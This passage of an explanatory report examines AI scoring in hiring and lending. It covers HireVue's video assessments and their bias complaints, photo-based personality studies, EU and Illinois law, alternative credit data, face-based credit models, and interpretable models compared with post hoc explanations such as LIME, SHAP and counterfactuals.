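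An American employer can't correct the gap by adding points to men's scores, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores by group. It could instead remove the features that reveal the most about gender. For a system like this one, that would mean discarding some of the voice measurements, which may lose little if most of the useful information is in the words. The 2021 model relied on word counts and is no longer typical, but newer models that analyse the voice could produce a similar gap.

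### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue used to include facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow, in its assessments. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue had claimed to measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", and EPIC (2021) argued that its tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue denied breaking the law. It stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the decision in January 2021.

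HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue did not explain how it calculated these percentages. If they refer to correlations, 0.25% is the difference between a correlation of 0.400 and one of 0.401, the same negligible incremental validity as in the earlier invented example.

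Zuloaga told SHRM that people's facial movements often closely matched what they said, so the images mostly repeated information the software already had. Facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter. Meanwhile, better language analysis had made the words more informative. Parker explained that the visual data were not worth the public concern they caused.

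These figures come from HireVue itself, which published no data to support them and had an interest in playing down the value of the feature it was dropping. But it had also sold that feature for years, and suppliers rarely volunteer that part of their product did almost nothing. The figures deserve extra weight because HireVue built its models for real jobs, while the academic studies used imaginary ones.

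Dropping the images left the problems with speech unresolved. HireVue commissioned an audit of one group of its ready-made assessments, used for hiring people early in their careers. The auditors recommended that the company investigate whether the system treated accents differently. They also found that candidates from minority groups more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". The system had difficulty scoring these answers and sent them to human reviewers, so minority candidates were more likely to have their interviews judged differently.

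### A Deaf employee's complaint

A complaint from March 2025 concerns the same weakness. According to ACLU's *HireVue Intuit Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who communicates in American Sign Language and in English with a deaf accent. She worked for the software company Intuit in Colorado and applied for a promotion that required a HireVue video interview. HR Dive reported that she asked for human-made captions to follow the instructions and questions. She alleges that parts of the platform had no subtitles and that Intuit refused her request, according to Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool*. She did not get the promotion, and says she received automated feedback advising her to practise active listening.

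The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. Public Justice (2025), one of those partners, says the technology works worse for deaf and non-white applicants. Both companies deny the allegations. No ruling had become public by early December 2026, but the EEOC must keep charges confidential while it handles them, so the lack of a public ruling is little evidence about the merits.

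The D.K. case points to a risk in scoring only the words, whatever the agencies decide. The text comes from speech recognition software, and if the software transcribes an unfamiliar accent wrongly, the scoring model evaluates an answer the candidate never gave. The score will still match the transcript, so a recruiter has to listen to the recording to discover the error. The alleged lack of captions is a separate problem, because it could make a candidate's answers themselves worse.

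In October 2026 the ACLU filed another complaint with California's Civil Rights Department, about Emotify, a test made by the company Criteria. In this test the applicants themselves interpret faces, by matching expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. An employer would need to show that the job requires this skill, which is more plausible for a counsellor than for an accountant.

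### Personality from a single photograph

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used software to estimate personality without an interview, from the LinkedIn photos of about 96,000 people with MBA degrees. They call the scores the "Photo Big 5", after the five traits that psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They found that the scores predicted pay, career advancement and job changes about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did.

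The software came from another research team, which had trained neural networks on photos of volunteers who also completed a personality questionnaire. In that team's tests, the scores from photos correlated with the volunteers' answers at between 0.14 and 0.36. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* pointed out that none of the MBA graduates took a personality test, so nobody knows how accurate the scores were for them.

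In a draft from March 2025, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) worked out, separately for men and women, which mix of traits went with higher pay in the first job after the degree. They compared the fifth of people whose photos best fitted that mix with the fifth whose photos fitted it least. The predicted pay gap was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. Adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and photo quality reduced it to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. After the same adjustments, Black men earned 3.5% less than White men, and Black women earned 7.3% less than White women.

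An employer can learn almost nothing about one candidate from such averages, which are taken over tens of thousands of people. On their own, the photo scores explained about 0.1% of the variation in business school rank among men and 1.2% among women. Guenzel and colleagues accept that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but argue that employers are willing to use other weak predictors, such as the rank of a candidate's business school.

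The photo scores for conscientiousness and extraversion also had a correlation of 0.70 among men but only 0.03 among women. Men who scored high on one trait therefore usually scored high on the other, while women's scores were almost unrelated. Men's and women's personalities are unlikely to differ that much in structure. Some of the difference probably comes from the software, which uses separate networks for each sex.

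Even if a photo score predicted pay very well, that would not show that faces reveal ability, because pay also depends on how other people treat someone. In a class of equally able graduates, recruiters might find half of the faces confident and offer those graduates better jobs. Software trained on the photos would then predict pay, although the two halves do not differ in ability. An employer that adopted the score would repeat the recruiters' preference, and the next set of pay records would seem to confirm the score. Guenzel and colleagues mention other people's reactions, genes and hormones as possible links between faces and personality, but leave it to others to separate them.

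The pay figures also limit the conclusions, because a data company estimated each salary from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. Two people with the same details would get the same estimate even if one did far better work, so the study can't show whether a face predicts who will perform better in a given job. Among people in the same occupation, the gap fell to 2.8% for men and 4.2% for women.

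Critics call this kind of research a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) criticised the underlying software before the MBA study used it. The paper recounts how physiognomy helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation, and argues that accurate prediction does not establish a cause. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025) was much more favourable to the study, but also described it as "somewhat of a comeback for physiognomy".

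The researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that nobody should read the study as support for using the method in hiring. In the 2025 draft, they called it "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", meaning that it judges individuals by the average of people who resemble them. They noted that even if a developer programmed the software to select equal shares of every ethnic group, it would still reject individuals within each group for their faces. A person who became more conscientious might also get no credit for it, since their face might not change. Unlike the criticism of physiognomy, this objection would apply even if the method worked.

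### A European ban and Illinois consent rules

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. An applicant's consent does not lift the ban. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

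Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only emotions and intentions that software infers from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements. Software may record that a candidate smiled, but may not infer that she was happy. It may also look for angry language in a transcript, because written words are not biometric data. Personality is not an emotion, so a system that estimated conscientiousness from a face without inferring emotions might fall outside the ban. It would still count as high-risk recruitment software, on which the Act imposes other duties.

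The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly too. An employer can't use it to monitor staff generally for stress or burnout, even to help them. Otherwise employers could justify almost any emotion tracking as concern for employees' health.

Illinois relies on consent instead. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has applied since 2020 to employers that use AI to analyse recorded interviews for jobs in the state. Before the interview, employers must tell applicants that AI may be used, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days. An employer that relies solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it accepts and rejects. But the act specifies no penalty and does not require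 employers to offer an alternative to applicants who refuse.

Illinois's older Biometric Information Privacy Act poses a greater legal risk to companies. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must give written notice and obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, although under a 2024 amendment they can no longer claim separately for each repeated scan. In February 2024, a federal court in Illinois let applicants who had recorded HireVue interviews pursue claims under the act.

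Under both Illinois laws, an employer can use a worthless video score as long as applicants have given the required consent. The European ban prevents this for scores based on inferred emotions, but it would also rule out a useful emotion-recognition system if anyone built one for hiring.

### Drivers who are falling asleep

Video analysis is easier to justify for detecting driver fatigue than for any of the hiring tools. A camera in a lorry cab follows the driver's eyelids, and software sounds an alarm if the eyes were mostly closed for too much of the past minute. A driver with closed eyes can't see the road, whatever the reason, so the software does not need to infer a hidden trait. Anyone who doubts an alarm can check it by watching the clip.

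The AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and its recitals give the detection of tired pilots and drivers as an example. A system that detects fatigue therefore falls outside the ban and does not need the safety exception. Software that used the same images to infer that a driver was angry would need that exception.

Fatigue detection easily passes the first two steps of the five-step test. Drowsiness bears directly on safe driving, and a record of working hours can't show how well someone slept. It is less clear whether a less intrusive method would work. Software can also detect drowsiness from steering and lane position without filming anyone, but these signs may appear later than those a camera picks up, or be harder to interpret on a winding road. If the employer needs a camera, the system can analyse the images inside the vehicle and delete them immediately, though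 this leaves no clip to check afterwards.

Whether drowsiness detection does more good than harm depends on what follows an alarm. Suppose the drivers in a fleet are dangerously drowsy 1% of the time, and the software detects 90% of the drowsy minutes and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it would give 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be wrong. This may be acceptable if the alarm is only a warning sound, because a false alarm is a brief annoyance and undetected drowsiness could be fatal. Reducing false alarms would still be worthwhile, since drivers may learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

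The same alarms would be poor evidence for dismissing a driver or refusing a promotion. People with drooping eyelids or reflective glasses might trigger more false alarms than their colleagues, and a long run of correct alarms could reveal a medical condition such as sleep apnoea. An employer that wanted to use the records this way would have to justify the new purpose. It would at least have to let drivers see the clips and explain them to a person who could disregard the number of alarms. For many problems, the employer would not need the drivers' names. If the alarms cluster at four in the morning on one route, it can change the timetable without knowing which drivers triggered them.

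## Do images and unconventional data improve loan decisions?

Lending researchers can check a model's predictions against what borrowers later repaid, whereas the interview studies had no record of how candidates performed in the job. By this test, bank transactions and traces of online behaviour improve predictions, although transactions add little when a lender already has a full credit history. The evidence that analysing faces improves predictions is much weaker.

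A conventional credit score summarises how someone has handled earlier debts, including whether they paid on time, how much of their available credit they use and what kinds of account they hold. It works badly for people who have rarely borrowed, and if lenders refuse them for lack of a record, they can't build one. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) cites a US regulator's estimate that 12.5% of American adults, about 32 million people, had no credit score in 2020. Most of them had a file at a credit bureau, but it contained too little information to score. They may have paid rent and bills on time for years without creating any record that the score uses.

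Researchers usually compare models by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

### What bank transactions add

Zhao and Cochran, of the US non-profit FinRegLab, analysed about 425,000 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They had each person's credit bureau records and bank transactions from before the account opened. They counted a borrower as having defaulted if they fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or had a similarly serious problem within 12 months. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One supported the publication.

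A traditional credit score had an AUC of 86.6%. Adding bank transactions raised it to 87.0% with logistic regression and 87.2% with machine learning. When the models used full bureau records instead of a single score, the transactions added only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Replacing logistic regression with machine learning on the same bureau records added 1.8 points, so a better method helped more than the new data. A machine learning model using only bank transactions reached 79.9%, which is useful if a lender has no other data.

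These averages describe people whom existing scores already handle fairly well, because Zhao and Cochran excluded anyone without a score. Their source included only about 2,000 people without scores. They expect bank data to help this group more, which is plausible, but they can't confirm it with their data. They also estimate that lenders could use bank data to score between 18 and 40 million Americans who lack robust credit histories. That estimate starts from an older count of 50 million people without scores, and its upper end exceeds the newer count of 32 million.

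More accurate predictions increased loan approvals for some groups but reduced them for others. The researchers simulated a cautious lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 3%. Adding transactions to the credit score, with logistic regression, increased approvals by about one percentage point overall. The approval rate rose from 9.6% to 11.1% for people with recent serious arrears, but fell from 41.4% to 38.2% for people with incomes up to $51,000.

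In a group of 1,000 such lower-income applicants, about 50 would default. The added data would reduce approvals by 32 and defaults by about half of one, which is about 60 lost loans for each default avoided. A lender with a 3% cut-off would give up only about 32 good loans to avoid one bad one, so the added data looks like a poor trade by the lender's own standard. This calculation is rough because it depends on a few dozen defaulters at most. With full bureau records and machine learning, the approval rate for the same group fell by only 0.9 points.

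Transaction data may be more useful for predicting repayment where credit bureaus hold less information. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on lending to small businesses in Malaysia, cites a study of two Indian lenders in which transactions on the lenders' own platforms predicted repayment about as well as bureau data. Using both predicted repayment better than bureau data alone.

### A furniture shop's digital footprints

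The best-known study of online behaviour, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), analysed about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small loan, averaging about €320. Customers who ignored three reminders counted as defaulting.

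The researchers recorded ten details that any website can collect, which they called a digital footprint. These included the type of device, the email provider, the hour of the purchase and whether the customer mistyped their email address. Default rates differed widely on some of these details. Customers on Android devices defaulted in 1.79% of cases, compared with 1.07% on Apple's iOS. Customers who bought between midnight and six in the morning defaulted about twice as often as average. The few who mistyped their email address defaulted in 5.09% of cases.

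The bureau score alone had an AUC of 68.3%, the digital footprint alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. Combining them worked well because their correlation was only about 0.1. In the interview research, by contrast, the face and voice mostly contained the same information as the words. For the 6% of customers without a bureau score, the footprint's AUC was also about 68% on purchases the researchers had not used to build the model.

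The gain of 5.3 points is larger than any gain from bank transactions in the American study, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the German shop had already turned away customers with a predicted default rate above 10%. Removing the easiest cases makes the remaining ones harder to rank. Berg and colleagues also did not test whether the footprint improves predictions for a lender that knows a customer's income. They suggest that owning an Apple device predicts repayment partly because richer people buy Apple devices. If so, the device might not improve predictions for a lender that has seen the customer's payslip.

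The same paper cites two studies of German banks in which adding the banks' own information, including account data, credit history and income, to a bureau score raised the AUC by 8.8 and 11.9 points. A customer's typing habits might therefore add little for a bank that has this information, though they could help a shop without it a lot.

Newer work has not settled whether unconventional data improve loan decisions. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) reports that phone characteristics, spending on subscriptions, online shopping habits and car ownership raised the AUC by 1.3 points over basic personal data. However, its dataset of Istanbul consumers was synthetic. It contains whatever connections its designers built in, so the result can't show how real borrowers behave.

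### Phone records and questionnaires

Lenders in countries with few credit bureau records often use mobile phone data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Björkegren and Grissen, who found that call records predicted whether borrowers in a Latin American sample repaid small loans. Call records could reveal, for example, whether someone keeps steady hours or regularly runs out of phone credit. They also show whom a person calls and how often, which gives lenders data about people who never applied for a loan.

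*Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), based on fieldwork in Kenya, shows how lenders obtain unconventional data. The telecoms company Safaricom controls the richest records and limits access to them, so start-ups built substitutes. One method was "SMS scraping", in which software extracts data from an applicant's text messages. These messages can confirm payments and so give evidence of income, but the same inbox may hold messages from a doctor or a partner. Other lenders obtained data on farming and sports betting through partnerships and informal agreements. The researchers found that developers relied on their own judgement of local habits to interpret the data, which increased the scope for misreading it.

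Psychometric questionnaires ask loan applicants about matters such as planning, risk and attitudes to debt, and a model relates their answers to the repayment records of earlier borrowers. Applicants know what they are telling the lender, but they also have an incentive to give the answers it wants. A model developed from borrowers who answered after receiving their loans may therefore lose much of its accuracy when the answers are used to decide who gets a loan.

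Some questions may measure circumstances instead of character. Someone who would spend an unexpected €200 immediately might be impulsive, or might have an overdue electricity bill. A lender should therefore test on real applicants whether a questionnaire's answers still predict repayment after accounting for income and debts.

### What borrowers' faces add

On peer-to-peer lending websites, individuals fund other people's loans and can often see a photograph of the borrower. *Love & Loans* (Ravina, 2025) examined how appearance affected lenders' decisions after accounting for credit quality, employment history and other financial information. Attractive applicants were 1.54% more likely to get a loan than average-looking ones and paid similar interest rates, but defaulted more often. Black applicants were 2.3% less likely to get a loan, paid higher rates than White applicants and were more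 likely to default. But where lenders were more racially prejudiced, Black applicants fared worse even though they were no more likely to default than others.

*Smiles in Profiles* (2022) covers Kiva, a website where people fund small loans. The study used software to score borrowers' photographs for about 140 features, and separated features a borrower can easily change, such as a smile, from those they can't, such as facial structure. Smiling borrowers raised money faster, but the changeable features did not predict who would repay.

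The most favourable result for software comes from *What's in a Face?*, an experiment with past applications for small cash loans in China. A model that used background data, including an existing credit score and phone bills, predicted repayment correctly in 78.6% of cases. A model that used only the positions of 81 points on the face was right in 80.5%. Combining the background data with the face score raised accuracy to 87.2%, 8.6 percentage points higher than with background data alone.

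There are good reasons to doubt that a bank would see a similar gain:

- About 77% of the borrowers repaid, so approving everyone would have been right 77% of the time. The background model was barely better than that, and its data did not include income or bank transactions.
- The researchers developed the face model from about 75,000 loans and the background model from about 10,000. Part of the improvement may come from the additional loans.
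- For applicants whom the real lender had refused, the experiment used repayment outcomes predicted by machine learning. If the accuracy test included them, it partly measured whether two models agreed.

In the experiment, 250 students at Peking University also decided on the applications and were paid for correct decisions. Seeing the borrower's face did not improve their choices. Without it, they were right about 60% of the time before they received feedback, which is worse than approving everyone. According to the appendix to *What's in a Face?*, the students gave higher creditworthiness scores to borrowers who were attractive, formally dressed or similar in appearance to themselves. None of these features predicted repayment. Showing underwriters photographs may therefore make their decisions worse, even if software could extract useful information from the same images.

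Some lenders have also analysed applicants' facial expressions on video. Biometric Update's *Banks in China testing facial micro expression detection for fraud reduction* reports that the Chinese company Ping An reviewed loan applications by looking for 54 brief facial movements that might indicate fraud. Standard Chartered was testing a system that its chief information officer compared to a lie detector. Neither account gives an error rate.

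Chang, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed video of loan applicants and found that those who showed more happiness were less likely to fall behind on repayments, while those who showed more fear were more likely to. The researchers link these expressions to how adequate and certain the borrower's future income is. If that explanation is right, a lender could learn the same thing more directly from an employment contract or a year of income records, without penalising someone who is simply nervous on camera. To justify using video, a lender would have to show that it improves predictions even after the lender has checked income, which an association between fear and late payment does not establish.

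### Images that check a fact or show an asset

Software that matches a selfie to an identity card often also tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A fraudster with a stolen card may use AI to generate a moving face and feed it into the lender's app in place of the camera image. To detect this, the software can have the applicant turn their head, or flash colours on the screen and check whether the skin reflects them.

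Ping An's system also aimed to detect fraud, but it relied on supposed signs of a person's intentions in their face. A selfie check only establishes identity, so its benefit is easier to define. Berg and colleagues report that 10 to 15% of the defaults at the furniture shop were fraud cases, so even a perfect identity check there could have prevented at most about one default in seven. It would not show whether a genuine customer could afford the furniture. Forgeries keep improving, so a lender has to repeat its tests with new ones.

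Suppose a mortgage lender uses software to value homes from photographs and lends up to 90% of the value, so a house worth €200,000 would support a loan of €180,000. If fresh paint leads the software to overvalue the house by 5%, the lender will offer €189,000, or 94.5% of the true value. The lender can compare such valuations with later sale prices and send a surveyor when a valuation looks wrong. It should still limit what the software analyses, since a photograph of a living room may show religious objects or children's toys that do not affect the price.

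For a farm loan, a satellite can show whether the applicant has planted a field and how the crop is growing. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light. Software therefore calculates a vegetation index from the two:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

If a patch of land reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 10% of red light, the index is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, which suggests dense green plants. Bare soil might reflect 30% and 20%, giving 0.20. Public satellites take images in which each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, so a half-hectare field fills about 50 pixels.

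The index is relevant to the farmer's future income, and the farmer can dispute it by inviting someone to see the field. But it can't show who owns the crop or what it will sell for, and clouds may hide the field for weeks. Using the images would also be harder to justify if the lender judged the farmer's wealth from the village roofs they show, because the lender would then be assessing the neighbours.

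### More borrowers, or more surveillance?

The main argument for unconventional data is that it lets more people borrow, and even small loans can help them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites research on M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that lends through mobile phones. About 34% of eligible people took a loan, and the loans made people roughly six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a loss of income. A lender that required a conventional credit history would have refused many such customers.

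This argument supports collecting new data from people without a credit history, but not from everyone, since the American study found only small gains for people with full credit files. A lender could ask for bank transactions only when the conventional score is missing or unreliable, and let applicants decide whether to provide them.

Proxies are a particular problem with digital footprints. Suppose that 70% of recent immigrants and 40% of other applicants use Android phones. A lender that estimated risk from phone type alone, using the German shop's default rates, would predict that 1.57% of the immigrants and 1.36% of the others would default. It would rate the immigrants as about 16% riskier even if both groups repaid equally well.

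Applicants may also change their behaviour once they know which data lenders use. Berg and colleagues point out that some signals are easier to imitate than others. Anyone can create an email address that contains their own name, so that signal will probably become less informative if lenders reward it. A new iPhone is expensive, so owning one may remain informative, but only because poorer applicants can't afford one. The researchers also worry that people would censor themselves online if they knew that lenders were watching.

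Applicants can usually respond better to a refusal based on financial data than to one based on facial features. Someone whose bank records show frequent overdrafts can reduce spending or explain that an employer paid late, but an applicant cannot change or explain the shape of their jaw. Lenders in the United States must give applicants reasons for a refusal, and facial geometry would not be a satisfactory reason.

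### What EU law excludes from credit assessments

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), limits credit assessments to financial and economic information and excludes special categories of data, as well as information from social networks. Article 19, in the copy on Lawplayer, also prohibits lenders from using such data if they find it in a credit database.

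The directive does not mention phone types, typing errors or facial expressions, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, interprets the rules as allowing only data about a person's financial and economic situation. Under this interpretation, a lender could use bank transactions to estimate income but could not use an Android phone or a frightened expression to estimate risk. The directive also requires information to be accurate, necessary and, where appropriate, verified. A payslip meets those conditions much more easily than an expensive phone does, though a lender might argue that the phone is also evidence of economic circumstances.

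Data protection law may still allow a lender to use device or email data to detect fraud, but the lender should keep fraud detection separate from the credit assessment. If a suspicious email address triggers an identity check and the applicant passes, the address should not lower their credit score.

The directive also helps people with little credit history, because it forbids lenders to base the assessment on that history alone. Rent payments and regular income can therefore count too.

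The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover lending, but the Act also bans "social scoring", which includes treating people badly because of unrelated social behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, credit scoring based on relevant financial data falls outside this ban if it does not use unrelated social data or lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A score that used someone's friendships or leisure habits would be harder to defend.

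### Comparing the data types

The gains below come from different populations and starting points, so their sizes are not directly comparable. For images used to check a fact or show an asset, the table gives the result a lender can test the software against.

| Data type | Measured gain or suitable test | Main risk | Less intrusive alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | 0.2 to 0.6 AUC points over bureau data (Zhao and Cochran) | Reveals health, religion and habits | Pass on only monthly income and regular bills |
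| Mobile-phone records | Predicted repayment in a Latin American sample | Exposes contacts and private messages | Proof of paid phone bills or rent |
| Online behaviour | 5.3 AUC points over a bureau score (Berg and colleagues) | Acts as a proxy for income or origin | Payslip or tax statement |
| Psychometric questionnaire | Test on applicants whose answers affect the decision | Coached answers; poverty mistaken for character | Questions about income and debts |
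| Borrower's face or expression | 8.6 points of accuracy over limited background data (*What's in a Face?*) | Penalises features that people can't change | Employment contract or income records |
| Identity check | Compare with known genuine and forged cases | False mismatches; new kinds of forgery | Branch visit or bank login |
| Photographs of property | Compare with later sale prices | Decoration distorts the value; private life on view | Recent sale prices of similar homes |
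| Satellite images of crops | Compare with recorded harvests | Clouds, wrong field boundaries, use for other purposes | Sales receipts from a buyer or cooperative |

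## Can an explainable model support a decision without making it?

Once a lender or employer has chosen which features to analyse, someone may still have to judge the resulting score. An underwriter who sees only "refuse, 75%" can accept the recommendation or ignore it, but can't tell whether it rests on a mistake. If she also sees the reasons for the score, she can compare them with what she knows about the applicant. This helps only if those reasons actually produced the score and she is free to act on them.

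### A loan model with three features

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how each feature changed the score. Suppose a lender uses this invented one:

score = 1.0 + 0.8 (no missed payments) − 1.2 (debt payments above 40% of income) + 0.5 (at least two years in the job)

Each number after the first counts only if the statement in brackets is true of the applicant. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. To turn a score *s* into a probability of repayment *p*, the lender calculates:

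p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment. The lender approves applications that score 1.6 or more, which means a chance of at least 83%. That cut-off would suit a lender that loses about five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

An applicant earns €2,500 a month and pays €1,200 of it, or 48%, on other debts. He has never missed a payment and has had the same job for six years. His score is 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, a 75% chance of repayment, so the model recommends refusal. Only his debts count against him. If he paid €1,000 a month or less on them, the model would not deduct the 1.2 points. His score would then be 2.3, a 91% chance of repayment, and he would qualify.

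With so few features, the lender can write out every possible result.

| Missed payments | Debt payments | Score with two years in the job | Score without | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 40% of income | 2.3 | 1.8 | Approve |
| None | Above 40% | 1.1 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| Some | Up to 40% | 1.5 | 1.0 | Refuse |
| Some | Above 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | Refuse |

The table shows that time in the job changes the score but never the recommendation, a flaw that is easy to miss in the formula. Unless the lender also uses the score for another purpose, such as setting interest rates, it has no reason to ask how long applicants have worked for their employer. An underwriter might also question the third row, where an applicant with moderate debts, a steady job and one late payment years ago falls short by only 0.1.

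An employer could build a similar model for delivery drivers that gives points for a licence, experience and weekend availability. A recruiter could then check each item against the application and see why one candidate ranked above another.

### Reconstructing the reasons of a complex model

Many models combine so many features that nobody can follow the calculation. A post hoc explanation uses a second method to explain such a model's output afterwards. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Anyone can test these methods on the small loan model by comparing their explanations with its formula.

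LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the complex model in the neighbourhood of one applicant. The software:

1. makes many altered copies of the application, with somewhat different debts, income and so on;
2. runs the complex model on every copy;
3. gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant;
4. fits a simple weighted sum to the results and presents its weights as the explanation.

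LIME's explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If LIME varied the man's debt ratio between 43% and 53%, every copy would be over the 40% limit and lose the same 1.2 points. LIME would then give the debt ratio a weight of about zero and leave out the only feature that counted against him. If the copies ranged from 28% to 68%, LIME would detect the effect but show a gradual slope where the real model has a single step. Because the copies are random, the explanation may also change between runs.

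SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from the average score of a comparison group and divides the gap between that average and the applicant's score among the features. It fills in the applicant's real features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. In a complex model, the order can affect these amounts, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders or a sample of them.

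Suppose that 70% of past applicants had no missed payments, 30% had debt payments above 40% of income and 60% had two years in the job. Their average score is then 1.5. The man's score of 1.1 is 0.4 lower, and SHAP divides this gap into +0.24 for his payment record, −0.84 for his debts and +0.20 for his job.

This correctly identifies the main reason, but the size of each number depends on the comparison group. If 90% of past applicants had heavy debts, the man's debts would contribute only −0.12, although neither he nor the model had changed. An underwriter might conclude that the debts hardly mattered. The +0.20 for his job is also misleading, because SHAP divides up the score without taking the cut-off into account, and time in the job can't change the recommendation.

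Software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for a small change to the application that would reverse the result. For the man, either paying €200 a month less on his debts or earning €500 a month more would be enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the applicant needs to hear about the change that is easiest for him, but the lender usually doesn't know which one that is. One change can also cause another. If the man earned the extra €500 by moving to a new employer, he would lose the 0.5 points for time in the job. His score would then be 1.8, which is still enough here, but with a cut-off of 2.0 the lender would refuse him again even though he had followed the advice.

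Even a true reason can be useless to the applicant. A woman with the same debts and job as the man, but with a missed payment, scores 0.3. Telling her that her debts are too high would be accurate, but if she reduced them she would score 1.5, and the lender would still refuse her.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) measured how often language models give explanations of this sort. The test covered seven sets of fixed rules, including those for US public housing and student aid, though none for loans. In six of the seven, when several reasons for refusal applied, fixing just one of them almost never changed the result. The five commercial models named enough reasons in 92% to 99% of such cases, while the weakest of the 20 models did so in 23%. The stated reasons were usually true, so checking their truth did not expose the failures. Asking a strong language model whether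 a person who acted on the explanation would then succeed worked better. A lender can make the same check directly by running the amended application through its model.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should not use "black box" models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model works well enough. If a post hoc explanation matched the black box perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

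An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. A second model built to explain them could imitate their predictions by using race, although the original models never did. In lending, a post hoc explanation might attribute a rejection to the applicant's postcode when the model had used income.

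Rudin also argues that reviewers often know something that is not in the data, but can't tell how far a black-box model's score already reflects it. Complicated models also need more data entry, which makes errors more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, has more than 130 inputs. If staff entered 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of assessments would contain at least one error, compared with 3% for the three-feature loan model. Rudin reports that a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS.

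Rudin argues that black-box models are seldom much more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful features in a table, as most credit data do. If she is right, the case for using them is much weaker. In 2018 she wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, and her work had included financial risk.

Credit data only partly support Rudin's claim. With full credit bureau records, Zhao and Cochran found that machine learning had an AUC 1.8 points higher than logistic regression. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, it would rank the good borrower higher in about 18 more. That could be worth a lot to a large lender. But when the models used only a credit score and bank transactions, the difference was 0.2 points. The comparison also doesn't fully test the claim, because a logistic regression with many terms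 is hard to follow too, and a carefully designed interpretable model might do better or worse than either.

Defenders of black-box models also worry that applicants will manipulate a model they understand. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so trying to raise it should make the borrower safer. This is convincing for debt payments but not for the digital footprints from the furniture shop, because opening an email account in your own name doesn't make you a better borrower.

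Suppliers also have a financial objection, because they can charge for a secret model more easily than for a rule that fits on a card. Interpretable models also take more skill and time to build. Rudin proposes a weaker requirement, under which any organisation that introduces a black box must report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. A lender would then have to show a gain of something like the 1.8 points, and a regulator could ask whether that was worth the loss of clarity.

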